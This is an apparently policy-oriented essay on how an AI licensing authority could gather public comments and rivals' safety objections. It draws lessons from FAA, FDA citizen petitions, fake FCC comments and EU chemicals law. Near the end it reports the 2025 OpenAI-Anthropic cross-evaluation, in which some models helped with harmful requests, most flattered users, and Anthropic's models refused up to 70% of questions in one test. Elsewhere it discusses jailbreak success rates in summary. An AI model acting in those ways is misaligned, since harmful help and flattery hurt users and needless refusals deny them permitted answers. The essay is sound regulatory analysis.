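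The public had no similar opportunity before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. The FAA issued no special condition for MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty reading from one sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019.

In August 2020 the FAA published a proposed directive listing the repairs each aircraft would need, along with a preliminary summary of its technical review. It allowed 45 days for comments and received more than 200, including some from pilots' unions, airlines, engineers and victims' relatives. In November it issued the final directive with detailed replies to the comments. It revised some instructions and crew procedures but kept the main repairs, including new software that compares two sensors. It did not require a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning,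 though Canada's regulator later did.

The commenters could read the list of repairs but could not fully check whether the repairs worked. FlyersRights, a passenger group, sued for the underlying technical documents, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit let the FAA withhold them as confidential business information. Commenters could still question the FAA's reasoning and suggest better pilot procedures, but they had to trust its interpretation of the test results.

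### Fake, mass and AI-written comments

Any procedure that accepts comments from everyone can attract fake ones. The best-documented case is the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat traffic equally. The New York Attorney General reported in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of more than 22 million comments were fake. They came from both sides:

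- A campaign funded by the broadband industry spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million comments supporting repeal. Nearly all were fabricated, many in the names of real people who had not agreed.
- A 19-year-old college student used software to send more than 7.7 million comments opposing repeal under invented names.
- Unidentified senders produced another 1.6 million comments opposing repeal under fictitious identities.

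The investigation did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fabrication. Marketing firms had promised to collect people's consent but mostly made it up. Three of the firms agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million.

The Commission repealed the rules and wrote that it had not relied on comments without substance. This makes the fake comments less likely to have decided the outcome, but people who sent genuine ones had reason to wonder whether anyone had read them. Mass campaigns are a different problem from impersonation, because each person who signs a shared letter has expressed a view. Mendelson criticises agencies for giving such views little weight on questions that depend on values.

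Generative AI makes fake comments harder to spot because it can word each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model far weaker than those now on sale to write 1,001 comments, which he submitted to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments received. In his follow-up test, people did no better than chance at telling such comments from human ones. He then told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

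In 2025 the air quality regulator for much of Southern California received more than 20,000 comments, sent through an AI-assisted campaign platform, opposing proposed limits on gas heaters. Its board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five. The Los Angeles Times later reported that when staff contacted a small sample of the named senders, at least three denied having written. The sample was too small to estimate how many comments were fake, and the board may have had reasons other than the comments for its vote.

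AI assistance alone is a poor reason to discard a comment. A small water company could use a model to turn its engineer's notes into the kind of detailed submission that large companies pay lawyers to write. Screening comments with software that tries to detect AI text would penalise that company and miss a careful impersonator.

In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended software for grouping identical comments and ways to deal with comments sent in another person's name. Grouping identical comments works less well if an AI model has reworded every copy, so an authority could instead group comments by the claim they make. It could also confirm email addresses, contact a random sample of senders and penalise impersonation.

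For an AI licence, the harder problem may be handling thousands of plausible but false reports of safeguard failures. The authority could require senders to submit the exact prompts, the model version and the result through a secure channel. Staff could then automatically run the tests that need the fewest resources. The sender's identity hardly matters if the failure is reproducible, but it does matter if the sender claims to run a hospital that depends on the model.

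### A procedure for a short AI review

Mark and Scher draw on both the FDA and the FAA, but the FAA's special condition is the better fit for public participation in a thirty-day review because it focuses comments on what is new about a product and leaves the routine parts to standards the public has already debated. The authority could publish a summary of the model on the first day so that a ten-day period for outside evidence could start immediately.

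The licensing authority should have to answer every significant point in the written reasons for its decision, briefly if necessary. The Regulatory Review's argument about court-enforced comment procedures suggests that this duty could favour companies that send the longest submissions. Limiting submissions to two pages per claimed fault, plus test results, would reduce that advantage. The FAA's exception for delay would be a mistake here, because almost every AI developer could say that waiting for comments would delay its release.

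Convening an FDA-style committee for every model would be too slow, because each one takes 55 business days, or about eleven weeks. A standing panel could work faster if the authority screened its members in advance and cleared them to see confidential results. The law should require the authority to consult the panel in defined circumstances, such as when its own testers disagree about a serious danger. Otherwise officials could avoid the panel in the cases where they needed it.

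The EU's 30-day comment period would use up the whole review, and it comes after the scientific work is done. But an AI authority should copy the EU's separation of the scientific finding from the decision. If officials think a model is dangerous but want to release it because it helps defenders, they should say so rather than lower their estimate of the danger.

None of this works without a useful summary. The FDA's division between public summaries and withheld raw data is a reasonable starting point. For an AI model, the summary should give:

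- the dangerous abilities tested, the results and the standard applied to each
- how the model compares with those already available
- how often testers got past the safeguards, and in which languages and products
- what nobody tested
- who would receive the model, and whether they could download and alter it
- the questions on which the authority wants evidence.

It should leave out working attack prompts and instructions for exploiting particular flaws. Norvane, the imaginary developer whose model can find flaws in a water control system, might publish this:

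> The model found serious flaws in 7 of 20 test versions of the control system, while the best model already on sale found them in 2. Testers made 500 attempts to get past the safeguards, all in English, and 6 succeeded. Norvane has since blocked 5 of the 6 methods. Customers will use the model through Norvane's servers and cannot download it. The authority seeks evidence of safeguard failures in other languages and of how quickly water companies install security fixes.

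The researcher would see that her Portuguese result fills a gap. The water company could report how many sites still run the vulnerable versions, and the rival could send its jailbreak for testing in case it is the method Norvane has not blocked. If Norvane had published only that its model had passed a thorough cyber evaluation, none of the three would know whether their evidence was new.

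## When competitors use safety procedures to delay each other

The rival that reports a jailbreak in Norvane's model may want to prevent an accident, delay a competitor, or both. If the authority holds back the model while it considers the report, the rival keeps customers it would otherwise have lost, and it keeps the revenue from them even if the authority later rejects the whole report.

### Why a losing objection can pay

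For a company that cares only about money, an objection is worth filing when:

> chance of delay × length of delay × daily profit protected > cost of filing + expected penalty

The daily profit protected is what the company would lose each day if the competing product were on sale. The expected penalty is the size of any punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

Suppose an objection has a 10% chance of delaying a competitor by 30 days, and each day of delay protects $1 million of profit. The objection is worth $3 million on average. If it costs $500,000 to prepare, filing it is profitable unless the expected penalty exceeds $2.5 million. An authority that caught only one abusive objector in 20 would need a fine of more than $50 million to deter this objection.

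The calculation does not include the objection's chance of success, so a weak objection is worth as much as a strong one if both cause the same delay. Lawmakers can probably change the length of the delay more easily than anything else in the formula. If they limited it to five days, the same objection would be worth $500,000, which barely covers its cost.

The formula shows when an objection is tempting, which is a different matter from whether it is dishonest or wrong.

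### Citizen petitions against generic drugs

The US drug industry has a long record of such objections. A generic drug is a cheaper copy of a brand-name drug. Its maker can rely on the original safety trials, but must usually show that the copy is bioequivalent, delivering the same amount of active ingredient at the same rate. *Citizen Petitions*, by Carrier and Minniti, reports that a brand loses 45% to 90% of its market share within a year of generics arriving. A brand company can try to postpone this loss by filing a citizen petition that asks the FDA to demand more tests of the copy.

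Carrier and Minniti studied 124 petitions filed from 2011 to 2015 against generic drugs awaiting approval. Of the 118 petitioners, 108 were brand companies. The FDA granted 8% of the petitions it decided, whereas in the previous decade it had granted about a fifth of brand companies' petitions against generics. It granted long petitions and late ones even less often. In the table, "exclusivity" means a period of legal protection from generic competition that is separate from a patent.

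| Petitions, 2011–2015 | Granted | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| All decided petitions | 9 | 100 |
| Longer than the year's average | 1 | 30 |
| Filed within six months of a patent or exclusivity expiring | 1 | 49 |
| Decided in the month when the FDA approved the generic | 0 | 11 |

Some companies filed petitions repeatedly. Teva sent the FDA eight about copies of Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug with sales of about $3 billion a year. Two of the petitions were more than 130 pages long. The FDA denied all eight, rejecting the last one 15 days after Teva filed it, and approved a generic on the day of that final rejection.

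The 8% figure depends partly on how one counts mixed answers. The FDA gave a mixed answer to 23 petitions, and Carrier and Minniti classed 17 of those as denials. In one case, the FDA refused to require more tests of generic versions of the eye drug Restasis but agreed to disclose the test methods it would accept. Carrier and Minniti counted this as a denial because it did not affect the generics, though someone who wanted the FDA to be more open might call it a partial success.

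The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* covers 265 petitions that the agency resolved between fiscal years 2008 and 2023. The agency denied 71%, granted 4% and gave a mixed answer to 22%. Petitioners withdrew the other 3%.

### How much delay the petitions cause

The FDA says that few petitions delay an approval. By its figures, nine of the 167 petitions it resolved in fiscal years 2008 to 2015, or about 5%, delayed a total of ten approvals. Earlier reports in the series put the delays at nine to 138 days. With a 5% chance of causing a delay, the objection in the illustration would still be worth about $1.5 million, three times its cost. A petition can therefore be a good investment even if it usually causes no delay.

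Carrier and Minniti consider the FDA's definition of delay too narrow. They point to six generics that the FDA approved on the same day it denied a petition against them, which suggests that it may have held back the approvals. But they also offer an innocent explanation. A company can challenge the denial of its petition in court, so an early denial might give it another chance to keep the generic off the market. Announcing both decisions together removes much of the reason to sue. In 2016 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to treat a same-day decision as proof that a petition was a sham.

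The true number of delays is probably higher than the FDA's count, because an application can lose time while staff answer a petition, even if the FDA never formally delays it. By law the FDA may delay an approval over a petition only to protect public health, so a delay does not by itself show abuse, and some of the nine petitions may have raised real problems.

### Petitions that were right

A company may have an innocent reason for filing a petition late. GaBI Online's *Delaying generics using citizen petitions* describes a study of 158 petitions from 2000 to 2012, in which 38% arrived in the last year before the FDA approved the generic. The researchers thought this suggested a motive to delay, but accepted that companies might not have known sooner about the problems they raised. The FDA has replied that many petitions contained data the petitioner already had.

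The one late petition that succeeded in Carrier and Minniti's sample concerned Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction. In response, the FDA decided that an application for a generic version should include data showing minimal impurities. A rule barring all late petitions would have excluded this petition.

In 2011, two drug makers, Lehigh Valley Technologies and Glenmark Generics, asked the FDA not to approve other companies' oxycodone painkillers unless they met limits on impurities that might damage DNA. The FDA agreed that manufacturers should meet such limits or supply toxicology studies. It refused to require the same impurity profile as the existing product, and it rejected extra stability tests as unlikely to yield useful data. The petitioners had combined a valid safety concern with demands that would have burdened competitors for little benefit, and the FDA could separate the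 two because it judged each request on its scientific merits.

### The Vancocin case

In 2004, ViroPharma bought the rights to Vancocin, an antibiotic for a dangerous gut infection. The drug had no patent protection, and ViroPharma had no other product on the market. Vancocin's US sales grew from about $40 million in 2003 to almost $300 million in 2011, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* filed in 2017 by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator.

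The FTC alleged that ViroPharma sent the FDA at least 43 submissions between 2006 and 2012, and sued it three times, to keep generic versions of its capsules off the market. ViroPharma wanted generic makers to run trials on sick patients, but the FDA was willing to accept laboratory tests of how the capsules dissolved. A consultant who had run the FDA's bioequivalence division warned the company that it could not win this argument without clinical data, but said its draft letter would at least get "something in front of the Agency very fast". In 2009 a panel of 16 outside experts unanimously rejected ViroPharma's position, and the company continued to file.

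On 9 April 2012 the FDA denied the petition and approved three generics. Vancocin lost 70% of its sales within a few months (Tyler 2020, *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma*). The FTC claimed that the FDA had been ready to approve a generic in 2010, according to Lincoln Daily News' *FTC sues Shire ViroPharma for fighting generic entry of Vancocin*. If so, two years of delay protected roughly $420 million in sales, or 70% of two years' revenue at the 2011 rate. Shire, which had bought ViroPharma in 2014, said the charges had no merit, BioPharma Dive reported.

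Shire won on a point unrelated to the quality of the petitions. The FTC had sued under a law that applies when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the rules. The petitions had ended five years earlier and Shire no longer owned Vancocin, so the trial court dismissed the case. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in February 2019, and the FTC did not appeal further. Dechert's *The Third Circuit Clips the Federal Trade Commission’s Wings* points out that the trial court had rejected Shire's claim that its petitions were legally protected. No court decided whether ViroPharma had broken competition law.

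In the formula, ViroPharma's penalty was zero. Tyler expects the ruling to make future cases difficult too. To sue while a petition is pending, the FTC may have to prove that the petition is a sham before the FDA has ruled on it. The FTC can still use its own administrative process, which is slower. In 2021 the Supreme Court weakened the deterrent further when it ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the law used against Shire does not let the FTC recover money for consumers.

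### Why the law protects self-interested objections

US antitrust law generally does not punish a company for asking the government to act against a competitor. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railroads that had campaigned for laws harmful to truckers, and confirmed it in 1965. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and officials need information from people with something to gain. Any restriction the government then places on the competitor is the government's own decision.

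The protection does not cover shams, and in 1993 the Supreme Court set a two-part test for deciding whether a lawsuit is one. A court first asks whether the case was objectively baseless, meaning no reasonable litigant could realistically have expected to win. If it was, the court asks whether the company was trying to hurt a competitor through the process itself rather than through the outcome. For a long series of filings, some courts instead ask whether the company kept filing without regard to merit. That standard fits the accusations against ViroPharma better.

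The test protects a company that reports a real danger out of greed, which is the right result if the aim is to learn about dangers. It also protects many weak objections, because an argument can have some basis and still be almost certain to fail. A 92% denial rate therefore doesn't show that 92% of petitions were shams. Since courts will punish only the worst cases, an authority has to rely mainly on procedures that make delay less profitable.

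### How well section 505(q) has worked

Congress tried to do this for drugs in 2007 by adding section 505(q) to the main US drug law. The section did not cover ViroPharma's first petition or the supplements to it, because the company had filed that petition in 2006.

The main rule lets the FDA delay a generic over an outsider's request only if the request is a formal written petition and the FDA finds, after reviewing it, that public health requires a delay. The FDA must then tell the applicant within 30 days which issues led to the finding and, where applicable, what further data would help. The FDA has since reported few delays. It approved 841 applications covered by the rule in the 2023 fiscal year and said that petitions had delayed none of them. The FDA's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* lists one 28-day delay for 2016 and none for 2017. But the FDA cannot properly approve a generic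 while it doubts that the drug is bioequivalent, so a plausible petition may still slow the review.

Congress also gave the FDA a deadline of 180 days to answer, and shortened it to 150 in 2012. The FDA has generally met this deadline, and missed it only once in the 2023 fiscal year. To do so, it has taken staff from other work, including work on petitions that raise safety problems but have no deadline. The rule thus gives priority to the petitions most likely to have a commercial motive.

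Companies can also work around a deadline by replacing one petition with another. In July 2012 Purdue petitioned against a generic version of its painkiller OxyContin. It filed a second petition on the same subject in August and withdrew the first in October. The FDA rejected the second petition 191 days after the first was filed, so Purdue gained 41 days beyond the 150-day limit.

Two more remedies are in a statement that the petitioner must sign under penalty of perjury before the FDA may consider the petition. The statement must name anyone paying for the petition and give the date the petitioner first learned the information in it. It must also certify that the petition includes known evidence against its own case. Naming funders would expose a company that filed through a patient group, but it adds little when a brand company files under its own name, as most do. Requiring the date did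 not end late filing, since 39% of the drugs in Carrier and Minniti's sample were the subject of a petition within six months of a patent or exclusivity expiring. But it does give officials a sworn date to compare with the company's records.

The last remedy is summary denial, which lets the FDA reject a petition without a full answer if the petitioner's main purpose was delay and the petition does not on its face raise a valid scientific or regulatory issue. Carrier and Minniti found that by 2016 the FDA had never used this power, although it was denying almost every petition. This is possibly because the FDA has to establish both the motive and the lack of merit, and proving the motive could easily take longer than explaining why the petition is wrong.

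In September 2019 the FDA published guidance on how it would recognise petitions meant to cause delay, and said it would refer them to the FTC. It identified no such petitions in the 2023 fiscal year. The number of petitions it resolved fell from 21 in 2018 to eight in 2019 and three in 2023, and the FDA thinks the guidance may have contributed. Most of the fall came after a draft was published in October 2018 but before the final version. Some of the decline may be a change in what the FDA counts, because the guidance also explains which petitions fall under section 505(q). The threat of being named in a report to Congress may still have deterred some companies.

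### Payments for withdrawing an objection

Even an objector with no competing product can profit from delay, by charging the applicant to withdraw the objection. Suppose Norvane expects to earn $2 million a day from its new model, and an objection has a 10% chance of delaying the release for 30 days. The objection costs Norvane $6 million on average, so Norvane would save money by paying the objector $5 million to withdraw.

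The FCC faced this problem in broadcasting, where people objected to station licences in the hope of a settlement. Under 47 CFR 73.3588 and 73.3589, anyone who withdraws an objection must now ask for the FCC's approval, submit any written agreement and swear that they received no more than their legitimate and prudent expenses, which they must itemise. The limit on payments also covers people who only threaten to object. A community group may still drop its objection in return for changes to a station's programmes or hiring, but the parties must show the FCC the agreement.

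These rules reduce the incentive to file objections to win a settlement, but they do nothing about a rival that profits from the delay itself. They also don't cover what happens to the evidence when a rival withdraws its objection. Withdrawing a true report of a jailbreak doesn't make the model any safer, so a licensing authority should keep the report and continue to investigate it.

### Which remedies would work for AI

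Short delays may matter more in AI than in medicine. A successful drug can sell for decades, while a better model may replace a new one within months, and customers who choose a supplier during the delay may not switch afterwards. The FDA's 150-day deadline is five times as long as the entire review under Executive Order 14409. A rival might gain a lot by delaying a release for even two weeks, the length of OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6.

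The most useful rule to copy is that an objection does not automatically delay a release. The authority should pause a release only if its staff have reproduced the reported failure, or if they explain in writing why the danger is serious enough to justify a pause without reproducing it. Limiting the pause to five days would leave competitors little to gain from a delay. At the end of the pause, officials would have to approve the release, attach conditions or refuse it. They may need longer if the developer plans to let users download the model, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

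The authority should answer objections in its final licensing decision. It should not set a separate deadline for answering them, because that would move doubtful objections ahead of other work. An objector should not be able to gain more time by filing a second objection, as Purdue did.

The sworn statement would transfer well to AI licensing, with additions. A rival should disclose any investment in the applicant, any contracts with it, and when it discovered the attack it is reporting. It should also say whether the attack works on its own models or on others it has tested. That would give officials an early indication of whether the applicant's model is unusually dangerous, though they would still have to check the report. If the rival withheld its evidence until the last day, the authority should penalise it but still consider the evidence, as the Suboxone petition shows.

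Summary denial would work better if staff did not have to judge motive. They could dismiss an objection in an afternoon because it contains no test result or repeats a point they have already answered. Fines should apply only to people who knowingly lie or conceal something. A fine for losing would deter a university researcher much more than a large developer, which could treat it as a business expense. Antitrust law can remain a last resort against long campaigns of baseless objections, but the FTC took five years to sue over Vancocin, a delay that would be far too long for AI.

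AI differs from the drug industry in that every developer will eventually be an applicant. Brand companies object to generic companies' applications far more often than generic companies object to theirs, so they have little reason to fear retaliation. An AI developer that files a frivolous objection may later face one to its own application. This could encourage restraint, but it could also lead developers to agree, openly or not, to keep quiet about one another's faults. A ban on paid withdrawals should therefore also cover promises not to object, and it should treat favours such as cheap computing power as payment.

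These rules would have little effect if rivals could avoid them by calling an official. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the Treasury Secretary in a conversation, with no sworn statement and no requirement to disclose what other models could do. Under section 505(q), such a conversation is not a lawful ground for delaying a generic drug. An AI licensing law could adopt the same rule for ordinary reviews by requiring officials to put any private warning into the written process before acting on it.

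## Obtaining and checking safety information from rivals

When a rival submits a written warning with a sworn date and a list of its own interests, officials know who wants them to believe it. They still have to check whether the warning is true, often with less knowledge of the subject than the rival has.

### What rivals know and why they may hold it back

Once a model is on sale, competitors can usually buy access and test it. They can also guess at its weaknesses without access, because developers build similar models by similar methods, so a jailbreak that works on one may well work on others. Competitors also see the attacks that criminals try on their own services, and the same criminals may try them elsewhere. A competitor may have built a safeguard that the applicant has told officials is impractical.

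A rival can mislead officials without inventing anything. It might report that an attack succeeded but omit that it took 500 attempts. It might test a version with fewer safeguards than the public product. Or it might not mention that older models give the same answer.

Rivals also have reasons to withhold safety information. A company that reports a jailbreak that also works on its own model risks restrictions on both models. Even when only the competitor's model has the flaw, a rival may benefit from waiting to report it. If the rival finds the flaw in March and the competitor's next licence application is due in September, reporting it immediately gains the rival little, while reporting it in September could delay a release. The competitor's existing customers would remain exposed in the meantime.

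### When opposing interests bring out the truth

Courts and regulators often assume that the facts will come out if each side argues its own case. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined this assumption in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. In their model, interested parties can withhold facts but cannot lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they present.

Under some conditions the decision-maker learns everything from a single party. Suppose Norvane, the imaginary developer, knows how many of 100 attacks got past its safeguards, and the official knows that it has this figure. If Norvane doesn't disclose it, the official assumes that all 100 did. A developer whose figure is zero would publish it to avoid that assumption. A developer whose figure is one would then publish too, because silence would group it with developers that did worse. The same reasoning applies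 to every figure up to 99, so only a developer whose figure is 100 has nothing to gain by publishing.

This works only if the official knows what Norvane wants and what it could disclose. An official who has never thought of testing in Portuguese won't be suspicious when the safety report leaves it out. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between interested parties does not generally solve this problem for an unsophisticated or badly informed decision-maker. It can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side then wants to reveal whatever the other wants to hide.

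*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines how to motivate people to look for evidence they don't already have. Suppose an authority hires one investigator to look for evidence both for and against releasing a model, and can base the pay only on the final decision. If the investigator finds strong evidence on each side, the findings cancel out and officials leave things as they are, as they would if the investigator had found nothing. The second search therefore earns no reward, so the investigator may skip it or hide one of the findings. If the authority instead hires two advocates, one for release and one against, each has a reason to search. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, allows contracts that also pay for the information itself, and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

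In a licensing case, Norvane profits from approval and its rival from refusal, so each already has a financial incentive to argue its side. But the conditions that make advocacy work hold for only some of the evidence about AI models.

| Assumption | When it holds | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can verify the evidence | The rival supplies prompts that staff can run | The fault appears once in many thousands of conversations, or the evidence is in customers' private records |
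| Officials know what each side could disclose | The law lists the tests a developer must run | Nobody has thought of testing for this kind of flaw |
| The parties' interests are opposed | Only the applicant's model has the flaw | The rival's model has it too |
| Each side can look for evidence | The model is already on sale | Only the applicant has the model |

Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* proposes a model in which the cost of producing evidence depends on how a party has behaved. An AI authority can apply a similar idea to make rivals' reports easier to check, by asking for evidence that is easy for an honest rival to supply and hard to fake. For example, it can ask for complete test logs, which a company that really tested a model already has. A company that made up a result would also have to make up logs that match the results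 when the test is repeated.

A flaw shared by the applicant's and its competitors' models is harder to uncover, because none of the companies wants to draw attention to it. Once accused, however, a developer becomes a good source on its competitors' models. After Amazon reported a flaw in Fable 5, Anthropic gained by showing that competitors' models could do the same things. But somebody has to make the first accusation, and for a shared flaw that person is more likely to be a researcher or a customer than a rival. This is a good reason not to limit participation to the companies that understand the technology best.

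### How much one report should change officials' minds

An example shows how much officials can rely on a rival's report before and after they check it. The figures are invented because nobody appears to have measured how often developers' reports about each other are right.

Suppose that 5% of the models that developers want to release have a serious flaw. Rivals report a flaw in 80% of the flawed models, and also in 20% of the sound ones, through error or exaggeration. The chance that a reported model really is flawed is then:

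> (0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 17%

The authority's staff then try to replicate each reported flaw by repeating the test themselves. They confirm 90% of the real flaws and mistakenly confirm 5% of the false ones. The table shows the results of both steps for 2,000 models.

| What officials know | Flawed models | Sound models | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
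| Nothing yet | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| A rival has reported a flaw | 80 | 380 | 17% |
| Staff have confirmed the report | 72 | 19 | 79% |
| Staff could not confirm the report | 8 | 361 | 2% |
| No rival has reported a flaw | 20 | 1,520 | 1% |

A rival's report more than triples the chance that a model is flawed. That justifies a test but not a refusal, because refusing every reported model would block 380 sound models to stop 80 flawed ones. If officials refused a model only after a test confirmed the report, they would block 19 sound models and stop 72 flawed ones, but they would let through eight flawed models that a rival had correctly reported.

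Exaggeration makes rivals' reports almost useless. If rivals reported a flaw in 60% of sound models, a report would raise the chance of a real flaw only from 5% to about 7%. Rivals are also reluctant to report flaws that their own models share, which makes the absence of a report less reassuring. If a rival's model shared half of the serious flaws and the rival reported only 10% of those, the chance that an unreported model is flawed would rise from 1.3% to 3.5%.

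A second rival's report would raise the chance from 17% to about 46%, provided the second company found the flaw independently. If both companies read about it in the same place, the second report would not raise the chance.

The replication figures also hold only if the staff's mistakes are unrelated to the rival's. If the staff run the rival's test software and it has a fault, they will reproduce the false result and count it as confirmation. With a 30% rate of false confirmation, a confirmed report would have only a 39% chance of identifying a real flaw. Even without shared faults, the assumed rates may be too optimistic. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings in which researchers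 obtained them. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as the systems become more complex.

### Safer alternatives in EU chemicals law

Rivals can give regulators useful information without accusing the applicant of anything. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, they can tell officials that a safer product already exists. The law bans some of the most hazardous substances after a set date unless a company obtains an authorisation. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) publishes the uses that an applicant wants to continue and invites outsiders to send information about alternatives. The European Commission makes the decision. Before granting an authorisation, it must often be satisfied that no suitable alternative is available and that the benefits of continued use outweigh the risks.

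A company that sells a safer substitute knows a lot about it and wants officials to know too. Its claims about the substitute are easier to check than a warning about a competitor, because officials can look at who already uses the product and for what. The company's main temptation is to overstate the range of uses the substitute suits.

In September 2016 the European Commission allowed the Canadian company Dominion Colour Corporation to keep supplying two lead chromate pigments, which cause cancer, for yellow and red paint. Sweden challenged the decision in court. According to EVISA (2019), it argued that the Commission knew several EU countries had almost entirely phased out these pigments and that there were plenty of alternatives. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, annulled the authorisation in March 2019. VATupdate (2021) reports that two years later the Court of Justice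 upheld the central finding that the Commission had not properly verified that alternatives were unavailable for the various uses.

The Commission had tried to manage its uncertainty by attaching conditions to the authorisation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021), companies that bought the pigments had to send ECHA information on the alternatives and detailed proof that they needed the substances. In effect, the Commission granted the authorisation before collecting some of the evidence for it.

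The General Court also held that if uncertainty about the alternatives remains after everyone has submitted evidence, the applicant has not met its burden of proof and cannot get the authorisation, according to a European Parliament summary. However, ECHA notes that an applicant may still get one when suitable alternatives exist in general but are not feasible for it, as long as it submits a plan to switch and the benefits of its use outweigh the risks.

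Sweden and campaign groups led the challenges to this authorisation, so the case is better evidence about officials' duty to examine alternatives than about competitors' honesty. Competitors still stood to gain. In the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019), an agency official welcomed the verdict as good for companies already developing less dangerous alternatives and said that being ahead should pay off.

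An AI authority could use this approach for safeguards. If Norvane says that it can't block dangerous requests in Portuguese without refusing many harmless ones, a rival could show that its product can. Norvane would then have to adopt a similar safeguard, explain why the safeguard would not work on its model, or commit to a date for adding one. But the authority should not refuse a model just because a competitor sells a safer one. REACH is meant to favour the makers of substitutes because it aims to replace hazardous substances. In an AI law, that rule would let the leading developer block everyone else.

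A rival that wins whenever doubt remains has a reason to create doubt, and can do so without proving anything. The authority should therefore apply the rule on uncertainty only to questions that the law requires the applicant to answer, and only after the rival has supplied something that staff can check. The court took about two and a half years to annul the authorisation, which is another reason to settle such questions before the decision.

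### What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company switched off some of the safeguards around its models so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Both companies published their results on the same day in August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models. An AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and another copy of Claude scored the results, in most cases without being told which model it was scoring. Two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks or making drugs. But OpenAI's reasoning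 model o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most tests. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's, was too ready to flatter or agree with users.

OpenAI (2025) reported similarly mixed results. Anthropic's models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were generally easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's reasoning models. They also refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts.

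Both companies' reports seem fair to the competitor, since each praised the other company's models and found faults in its own. The conditions encouraged fairness, because each company knew that the other was about to publish, the models had been on sale for some time, and no licence depended on the results. A company may be less fair when it tests a competitor's unreleased model while its own sales are at risk.

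The exercise also showed how a well-meaning tester can misjudge a competitor's model. Anthropic ran most of its tests through software it designed for Claude. Largely as a result, GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all conversations. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak scenarios, Anthropic's models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

A company's own tests can also make a competitor's models look safer than they are. Some of OpenAI's attack prompts came from people who had worked out how to defeat OpenAI's models, and OpenAI reused those prompts on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's models did well, but they may have had weaknesses that the prompts did not expose. Both companies warned against exact comparisons, and Anthropic said that they had exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. If a licensing authority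 received only one company's scores, it would need to give the other company the same chance to correct them.

The companies drew different lessons. Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated testing to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work, because it takes a lot of organisation and the testers don't know the other company's models well. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would be easier to expand. OpenAI wanted more standardised testing software and saw a role for independent evaluators such as CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. An authority could combine these approaches by publishing a standard set of tests and running the most sensitive ones itself.

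### Information-sharing and its successors in 2026

Developers also exchange warnings privately. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to attack them and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, under rules intended to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. The Forum also planned to try sharing with other frontier developers. The update doesn't give figures for how many warnings members sent or how many flaws they fixed, so outsiders can't judge how much the agreement has achieved.

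This arrangement suits shared flaws better than a licensing contest does, because a company can warn others about a jailbreak without asking anyone to restrict its own model. But the members decide what to share, and the government may never hear about it. According to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (2026), a developer may choose to tell officials about a new danger, and such exchanges can be informal and depend on what both sides find useful. The Forum distinguishes this from incident reporting, in which companies typically report to an authority within a set period after something goes wrong. Neither category covers a company that knows of a flaw in a competitor's model before anyone has exploited it.

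A deal between OpenAI and Anthropic to repeat their 2025 tests of each other's models appears to have failed. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had discussed a contract. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the report, adds that the contract covered only models already on sale and that both companies promised not to keep each other's data. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the talks as continuing, but two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relayed a report that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

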